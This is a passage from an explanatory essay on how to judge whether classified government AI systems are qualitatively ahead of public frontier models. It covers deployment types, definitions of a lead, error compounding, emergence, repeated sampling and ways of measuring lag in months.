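# Measuring whether classified government AI systems are qualitatively ahead of public frontier models

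## What counts as a classified government AI system?

A classified government AI system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a government runs under secrecy rules, regardless of who built or trained it. The best-documented examples are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarize documents and write computer code. Intelligence agencies want these models because the volume of classified information grows every day (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*), and they cannot enter that information into an ordinary commercial chatbot without risking a leak.

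A system's secrecy concerns who may use it and what data it handles, and doesn't indicate how capable it is. An agency may be running an unmodified commercial product, a version that a company has adapted for it, a model that a company is still withholding from the public, or a model that the government trained itself. Each could differ from public AI for different reasons, so a claim that "the government's AI" is better or worse means little unless we know which kind of system it refers to.

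### Classified networks

A classified network is a computer network that a government keeps separate from the public internet and opens only to people with a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. According to the German broadcaster DW, the United States sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret.

The Pentagon has a separate scale of Impact Levels for cloud computing, in which a provider runs computers on a customer's behalf. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) lists four levels in its rulebook, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 are for more sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for classified information up to secret. Users reach a Level 6 cloud through private connections to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret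 communications, or through other approved circuits. The provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to this work and keep it separate from its other machines, but DISA still expects it to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial service. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such cloud, Azure Government Secret, which shares the architecture of the company's ordinary cloud but is operated by cleared US citizens.

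Impact Level 7 is harder to define. DISA's list stops at Level 6, with a note that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above secret. In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the War Department, used the label without defining it when it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says it supports "highly restricted data", but DW puts both levels at secret or below. The Breaking Defense description fits DISA's rules better because Level 6 already goes up to secret, though the Pentagon could conceivably use Level 7 for secret material with extra access restrictions.

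Anyone with an account can test a public model, either by typing questions into a website or by sending thousands of them automatically through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Neither method reaches a model on a classified network. A tester would need a clearance, an account and an official reason for access, and could not freely take the results out, because answers that draw on secret documents may be secret too. Even suppliers need special arrangements to get access. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a review of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. Its subjects include how vendors obtain authorization, network access and accounts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

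Plenty of government AI runs outside these networks. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the War Department. It is secure and closed to outsiders, but it is unclassified, so news about it is weak evidence about what runs on classified networks.

### Where the models come from

In the simplest arrangement, a company copies a commercial model onto a classified network. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an "air-gapped" cloud (one not connected to the internet) for US intelligence agencies. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Manson that only the US government could reach the network and that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. The project took 18 months, during which Microsoft also overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa. When the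 service went live, the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it.

Microsoft made the copy static, meaning that it can read the files analysts give it but does not learn from them. One user's secrets therefore cannot enter the model and appear in an answer to someone else. The copy also gains no general ability from operating in a classified setting. It may well answer questions that the public version cannot, but only because someone has given it secret documents. An outsider therefore learns very little about the model from hearing that a classified system answered a question ChatGPT could not.

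Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems in late 2024, hosted by the defense software company Palantir, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic later wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and began replacing Claude with models from other companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the transition was about 90% complete, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The following month, the Pentagon said it had ended its use of Anthropic's tools, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian report that relays the BBC. A comparison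 with "the Pentagon's classified AI" therefore needs a date and the name of a model, or it may describe a system that is no longer in use.

A company can also adapt a model for security agencies before it installs it. The clearest example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a custom set of models, already in use at the highest level of US national security and open only to people who work in classified environments. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the models could operate in top secret environments. Anthropic named four improvements:

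- the models refuse less often when they handle classified information;
- they have a better grasp of intelligence and defense documents;
- they are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter for national security;
- they interpret complex cybersecurity data better.

These are a seller's claims, and Anthropic attached no test scores to them. Some, such as better command of a dialect, describe a gain in ability. Refusing less often instead changes which tasks the model will do, and the ordinary Claude might do those tasks equally well if Anthropic allowed it.

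Anthropic treats adapted models and unmodified copies as separate products. In a statement on its defense work, it mentioned Claude inside Palantir's software on classified networks separately from its custom-built Claude Gov models. Press accounts often conflate the two. Adapted models do not always run on classified networks, either. The military products ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government run on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified.

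An agency may have early access to a model that ordinary customers cannot buy. The model may be restricted, meaning that a company has announced it but offers it only to selected partners or agencies, or undisclosed, meaning that the company has neither announced nor released it. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited that model to around 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. The report relied on two unnamed sources. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. In June, DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gave the report some support, because losing access suggests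 that the agency previously had it.

Google was more open about a similar arrangement. In September 2026 it withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* in Hürriyet Daily News.

An AI system counts as classified once a government agency runs the model under the agency's own secrecy rules. Early access alone is not enough, because when an official logs in to a company's own servers, the company still runs the model and can watch, change or withdraw it. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos Preview, so that case may or may not qualify.

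An agency may sometimes receive results without receiving a model. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that in December 2026 the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Such discoveries could have come from an unreleased model or from skilled use of a public one, so the disclosure does not show that the agencies had early access to any model.

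Finally, a government could train a model itself, using its own data, computers and staff rather than building on a company's model. A report that an agency "developed" an AI tool does not establish that the agency trained the model. For example, in October 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered a pilot of ACME, a set of AI-aided tools for deciding which documents to classify. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* credits the Department of the Air Force with developing the tools, but such tools can run on anyone's model, and writing them takes much less work than training one.

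Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller, specialized set of examples, makes it slightly harder to say which systems are adapted commercial models. Anthropic planned prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data under an agreement worth up to $200 million. These would still be adapted commercial models, because most of their ability would come from the company's original training.

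A government-trained model would also be the hardest kind to learn about. Companies that sell to intelligence agencies have a reason to advertise it, and nearly everything above comes from a company's announcement, a contract or a dispute over a contract. An agency that trains its own model in secret has no such reason, so we would expect to hear nothing about the model whether or not it exists.

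Most of the documentation is American. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This is early access to an American company's restricted model, not evidence about systems Britain may have built. The American record isn't evidence either way about China.

### The public frontier and the company frontier

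People who ask whether a government is "ahead" are usually comparing its AI with the AI they can use themselves. The public frontier is the best performance at a given date among models the public can use or buy. The company frontier is the best performance of any model inside the AI companies, including models the companies restrict or have not disclosed.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney use this example to argue that companies increasingly keep to themselves systems well ahead of what the public can access.

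A more recent case is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra with extra training for finding software flaws. OpenAI gave it to a small group of vetted security customers in November 2026. OpenAI said the restricted model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited.

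A government can be ahead of the public frontier but behind the company frontier. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives an agency access in March and sells it to the public in June. In April, the company finishes a better model, which it keeps to itself. In May, the agency is ahead of the public but behind the company. If the agency then keeps its copy unchanged for two years, it may fall behind the public too. An agency that gets its models from companies can overtake the company frontier only by adding something of its own, such as further training or better software around the model. A government that trains its own models could in principle overtake the company frontier without the companies knowing.

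### The vocabulary of testing

Deciding which system is ahead requires testing, and test scores depend on much besides the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, OpenAI's ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit specified software flaws. OpenAI reported scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can do far more in one harness than in another. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, and that the military used it more like a chatbot than like an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. An unnamed official complained to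 Vincent about the unclassified GenAI.mil, saying that work that took four hours on government systems, which had no API access and no way to build agents, took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This may be one office's experience, since the War Department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform by May.

An inference budget is the computing power, time or money that a system may use on one task. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux operating system reportedly cost $1.2 million. If a rival model failed to match the result on a budget of $1,000, that would not prove it was the weaker model.

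Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by rewording instructions or building better tools for it. Users do some of this without calling it elicitation. Military staff who worked with Claude for months learned which prompts worked poorly and which answers needed checking, and they had to start again with its replacements. A model that testers have used for a week may score lower than a weaker one they have used for a year.

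Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a model can score zero because it refuses to answer or because it can't. OpenAI says its restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, does better than its Astra model on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If that is right, GPT-6 Cyber is more capable as well as less restricted by safeguards. Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov refuses less does not, on its own, show that Claude Gov is more capable.

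## What would it mean for such a system to be qualitatively ahead?

OpenAI's ExploitGym scores for GPT-6 Cyber amount to a claim of a lead in degree: the model solves more problems of the same kind than its predecessor. People who suspect that a government is hiding something far better usually have a lead in kind in mind. "Qualitatively ahead" could mean at least four things:

- a task threshold: the classified system reliably does a kind of task that public models cannot do at any practical budget;
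- a large lag: the public frontier is a model generation or more behind;
- a different method: the system works on a principle that public models do not use;
- a decisive effect in use: the system changes the outcome of an operation, a negotiation or a war.

### Choosing a definition

A lag can indicate how long a lead might last, but not whether the lead is qualitative. Version names don't settle this either, because companies choose them, and a new version may bring new abilities or only succeed more often at tasks the old one could already do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did on 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Claude Fable 5, its successor Fable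 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, while GPT-6 Astra solved two. Three of the five were newer versions of another model tested, and of those only GPT-6 Astra solved anything its predecessor had not.

A different method might well explain a secret lead, but a system can have either one without the other. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, quotes Wei and colleagues (2022), who defined emergence as occurring when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". If they are right, an agency could get qualitatively different behavior by using the public method with more computing power. A new method may also change little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six popular algorithms for training models to reason and found that they performed about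 equally well. Outsiders would also struggle to apply a definition based on method, because an agency could demonstrate what its system does without revealing how it works.

Governments ultimately care about a system's effect in use, but that effect depends on much besides the AI. If an agency used an ordinary commercial model to find a flaw in the one router protecting an enemy's command network, the effect could be decisive even though anyone could have bought the model. A much better model might have no effect if nobody trusts it enough to use it. Each operation also happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with a public model to see whether the outcome changes.

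The threshold definition is the one that testers can check. They can fix the tasks, the budget and the required success rate in advance, run both systems, and find that the claim is false. They would need more evidence than the Erdős results provide to show that GPT-6 Astra has a qualitative lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on such problems. In further attempts, Astra solved one of its two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, which is reliable by most standards. But Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each problem, too few to show that it cannot solve them, and two problems are too few to represent a kind of task.

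The example also shows the definition's weaknesses. The result depends on the budget. Astra solved three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 each, when Epoch AI raised the $300 limit. The result also depends on how broadly the tester defines a "kind of task", since almost any two models will differ on some narrow enough category. It can become outdated as soon as a company releases a better public model. "Reliably" and "cannot" are the hardest words to define, because each depends on unstated arithmetic that can make a small gap look enormous.

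### How small differences become large ones

In some tasks, such as a simulated break-in where every move depends on the one before, every step must succeed. If such a task has 32 steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 3% (0.9³²). With 98% reliability per step, the chance is about 52%. In five attempts, the 90% system has an 84% chance of failing every time. A tester could easily conclude that it lacks an ability the other system has, when the difference is eight percentage points per step.

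*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a system can complete from its reliability on each step. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the required chance of finishing, the longest task is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, that gives about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step and 34 at 98%. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects a mistake.

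Real models break these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have that problem, but they still differed in how long they could keep adding. The best of them in 2025, GPT-5, managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, about five times the 432 managed by its nearest competitor, Claude 4 Sonnet, though both could plainly add.

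Researchers have also disagreed about whether the risk of failure stays constant on more realistic work. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the usual data can't establish that either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. The 32-step figures therefore illustrate how errors compound, and shouldn't be used to forecast how any particular system will perform.

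"Reliably" needs a stated success rate, because a system that finishes a task 52% of the time may be good enough for a hacker who can start again but useless for someone who has one chance. To finish the 32-step task 80% of the time, a system would need about 99.3% reliability per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, also found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. A classified system could therefore have a qualitative lead at one required success rate but not at another.

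### Are sudden jumps real?

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the apparent jumps came mainly from the scoring rule. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets every digit of a five-digit answer right. As models grow, their accuracy on each digit may improve smoothly, but the chance of getting all five right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. If the tester counts wrong digits instead, the improvement looks gradual.

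Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication and addition problems. The jump disappeared when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with one that gave partial credit. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, they found that the small models had been scoring slightly above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a similar case. Scores on a multi-step reasoning test stayed near zero and then rose sharply in models trained with more computing power, but a trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last.

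Other researchers found jumps that remained after a change of scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of the twelve tests, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers rescored two of these four tests using the probability a model gave to the right answer, which can change gradually, and found the same pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that the BIG-Bench analysis could miss real jumps. For example, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of that analysis's cutoff for emergence.

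Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that combines both views. They trained small models from hundreds of different random starting points and tested them on sums longer than any in their training. Models of the same size split into those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that hadn't, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A jump in a single model's ability can therefore be genuine even though the odds of a jump change smoothly with size. If this holds for the largest models, which nobody has trained hundreds of times, two developers could train a model the same way and only one might get a particular ability, so a government could gain or miss a lead partly by luck.

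For a claim about secret AI, I would not throw out a jump merely because it depends on an all-or-nothing score.

An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps doesn't get the files, so an all-or-nothing score is the right way to measure whether an intrusion succeeds. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues is more relevant to how long the gap will last. If compounding errors explain the gap, a public model may need only slightly better reliability per step to close it, perhaps in its next release. Testers can check for this by recording how far each attempt gets. They can also vary the scoring method, the selection of tasks and the wording of the instructions, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a claim of emergence is stronger when it survives such checks.

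### How repeated attempts erode "cannot"

A system that fails once may succeed on another try. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. A 1% chance per try becomes about 99% over 500 tries. In the 32-step example, the system with 90% reliability per step needs about 21 tries to match the better system's 52% chance of success in one try.

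When an agency trains a commercial model further, the training may only make rare successes common. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained models did better when each had one try, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before such training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once when it had 64 tries at each.

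Further training can sometimes do more than that. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that solved none of a family of problems in 128 tries solved all of them after staged reinforcement learning. An agency with good training data could conceivably gain a real threshold lead this way, although the result comes from a small model and one family of problems.

The 500-try calculation depends on the tries being independent, and tries by the same model at the same task usually aren't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that repeated runs tended to succeed or fail together. Zhao reports that all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. The benefit of 500 tries therefore depends on how a model's 1% average success rate is spread across tasks. If the model has a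 1% chance on each try at every task, it will solve nearly all of them, but if it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, it will still solve only one in a hundred.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a case between these extremes. GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of difficult mathematics problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with diminishing gains from later runs. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more tries at each, and it failed every time. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 can't solve them, because if the tries are independent, 132 straight failures on one problem are still compatible with a success rate of about 2%. Testers can only show that a success rate is below some level, which is why the definition needs the words "at any practical budget". As Yue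 and colleagues note, even random text would eventually contain the right answer given an extremely large number of tries.

Someone also has to recognize the success. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that more tries make a good answer more likely to appear but no easier to pick out. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models eventually produced a correct answer to more than 95% of the problems in one test, but the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving at around 100 tries. If a model is right 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, the checker will almost certainly have accepted something after 500 tries. But about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and more tries won't change that proportion.

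Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in computer programming. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed a basic set of checks but failed a fuller one. Some could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The claim that a weaker model cannot match a stronger one is therefore more reliable for some kinds of work than for others. A mathematical proof or a software exploit is fairly easy to check, so repeated attempts may be enough to close the gap. An analyst who asks for an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions has no quick way to pick the best of 500 answers. A few failed break-ins on a live network may also alert the target, so a number of tries that is practical in a laboratory may not be in an operation.

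### Advantages that look like a capability lead

A classified system can outperform a public one for reasons that have little to do with its model's ability. It may have fewer safeguards, secret data, a larger inference budget, or better integration with the tools, databases and people it needs. These are all real advantages, and an opponent may not care which one is responsible. But a public user could match a larger budget by spending more and better integration by doing the engineering work, and neither would give the public model an ability it lacks.

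Information is especially easy to mistake for skill, even in public tests. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems no other model had solved. It was also the only model that could search the web, which Epoch AI considered the likely explanation. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a version of GPT-5.4 that solved a problem no model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Epoch AI could work this out because it ran the test. Separating information from skill in a classified system would take an experiment that gives it and the public model the same resources.

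What counts as "practical" also depends on the user's budget, since an intelligence agency can spend far more than a student. The sensible standard is what a well-funded public user, such as a large company, could spend on the task. With a lower limit, a government could appear qualitatively ahead simply by paying more to run the same model.

### Three hard cases

The four definitions give different answers for three systems that a government might plausibly run:

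| System | Task threshold | Large lag | Different method | Decisive effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public model with refusals removed | No, if the comparison sets safeguards aside | No | No | Possible |
| Public model given classified files | No | No | No | Possible |
| Codebreaking system that is weak elsewhere | Yes, in codebreaking only | Unclear | Possible | Possible |

The threshold definition should compare a system with what the public model could do with its safeguards off. Otherwise, a public model that always refuses to write an exploit would fail at any budget, and the same model without refusals would count as qualitatively ahead of the public version. In some cases, a company will both remove refusals and add specialized training. GPT-6 Cyber looks like one of these cases, but its higher scores alone don't establish that there is a threshold between it and the public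 model.

A model can gain abilities from classified files if it is trained on them, but not if it only reads them, as Microsoft's static copy of GPT-4 does. For example, a model trained on decades of intercepted calls might understand a dialect that barely appears in public text. If a public model couldn't pick up the dialect from a few recordings in its prompt, the agency could have a threshold lead in that dialect.

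The codebreaking system has a qualitative lead if it reliably breaks a type of cipher that public models cannot, even if it is worse than they are at everything else. The claim has to name the task, because a lead in codebreaking does not establish a lead in AI generally. It also matters whether the AI system itself is breaking the cipher. If it once discovered a mathematical weakness and the agency's staff then wrote an ordinary program to exploit it, the agency has a valuable secret, but a public model told about the weakness might exploit it just as well. A better test would be whether the system can find another weakness in an unfamiliar cipher.

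## In what units can the size of a lead be stated?

Once testers have named the task on which a secret system is ahead, they can state the size of its lead as a difference in test scores, a number of months, a length of task, or a distance on a scale of ability estimated from many tests at once. A lead that looks large in one of these units can look trivial in another.

### Raw score gaps

The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores on the same test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US standards institute NIST, has published many such pairs of scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, with American models that include Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. On PortBench, where models rewrite a software tool in another programming language,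 Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 92.9% and 91.4%. The gap between the two models is therefore 38.4 percentage points on one test and 1.5 on the other.

A percentage point also means more in some parts of the range than in others. A model that improves from 50% to 55% makes a tenth fewer mistakes, while one that improves from 94% to 99% makes five-sixths fewer. Scores can also change when the model and the benchmark stay the same. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, American and British testers jointly scored it at 24%.

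### Months of lag

To state a lead in months, a tester picks a score and compares two dates:

lag = date the public frontier reaches the score − date the secret system reached it

Suppose a secret system reached a score in March, and the first public model to match it came out in July. The secret system's lead is four months. If a public model had already reached that score the previous November, the lead is minus four months, meaning the secret system is behind.

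The right date for a public model is its release date, because the public frontier includes only models that people can get. A classified system has no release date, and an outsider may know only when an agency tested it. If the agency tested it in June but it could have earned the same score in January, its true lead is five months longer than it appears.

The definition works much better for a secret system that is behind than for one that is ahead. A public model has already reached the score of a system that is behind, so anyone who knows that score can look up when this happened. If the system is ahead, a tester can state only a minimum lead, and any larger figure is a forecast until a public model reaches the same score. For example, a tester in May who knows that the system reached its score in March, and that no public model has matched it, can say only that the lead is at least two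 months.

To make that forecast, the tester needs a scale on which public models have improved fairly steadily. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4. That is 17 points in 14 months, or about 15 points a year. If a secret system were 5 points above the public frontier and the frontier kept rising at that rate, public models would catch up in about four months. If the tester measures progress from GPT-5 in August 2025 instead, the rate is about 13 points a year and the forecast becomes about four and a half months.

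A sudden jump in ability would distort the forecast far more than the choice of starting point would. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. A forecast made in March from the earlier trend would probably have overstated how long a secret lead in hacking could last.

A trailing system's lag in months measures how much earlier another system reached the same score, not how far the trailing system is from the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, which put GLM-5.2 9 points behind.

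### How researchers measure existing gaps

The best-developed studies of lag measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. This is the easier case because anyone can test the trailing system, but the studies still show how much a lag depends on the way researchers calculate it.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating all the ECI scores each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch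 AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

The 5% rule favors the system that is behind. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. (At 15 points a year, 8 points would take 6.4 months.) The rule favors the trailing system more as scores become noisier. A secret system tested on only a few benchmarks would have a noisy score, so the rule could lead to the conclusion that the public had caught up when it hadn't. Even well-tested public models have uncertain scores. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 155 to 166, so a 5-point lead would be hard to establish from two scores calculated separately by different testers.

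AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, 18 of them suited to technically minded beginners and 8 requiring an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well as a model released five months before it.

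AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten runs of 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the long tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

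CAISI (2026) covers more subjects. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five subjects equal weight. CAISI committed to these benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them have private questions, so developers could not simply have trained on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale, against 1260 for GPT-5.5. That put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Results on a different set of tests, chosen by DeepSeek, implied a lag of about two months. A company that sells models to an intelligence agency could also choose flattering tests, and outsiders may not be able to run others.

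GLM-5.2 has been through enough evaluations to show how far the answers can differ for one model:

| Scale | What GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Combined cyber scale (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
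| Combined scale, all subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

CAISI names the matching models but doesn't state a lag, so the months in its two rows come from release dates. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

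Part of the spread comes from whether developers can prepare for a test. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch AI suspects that the developers of open models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because some private testers rent open models from hosting companies that run them badly. Public benchmarks could also understate a classified system's abilities if its developers cared only about an agency's own work and never tuned it to those benchmarks.

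The choice of scale can also change the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that in May 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models was widening on CAISI's scale but had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. It adds that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. More recent estimates of the lag are mostly fairly high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study that put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, and a September study that put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

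### A common scale of ability

CAISI's combined scores come from item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. According to *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, the ECI uses it too. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one number for each model's ability and one for each question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is:

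P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

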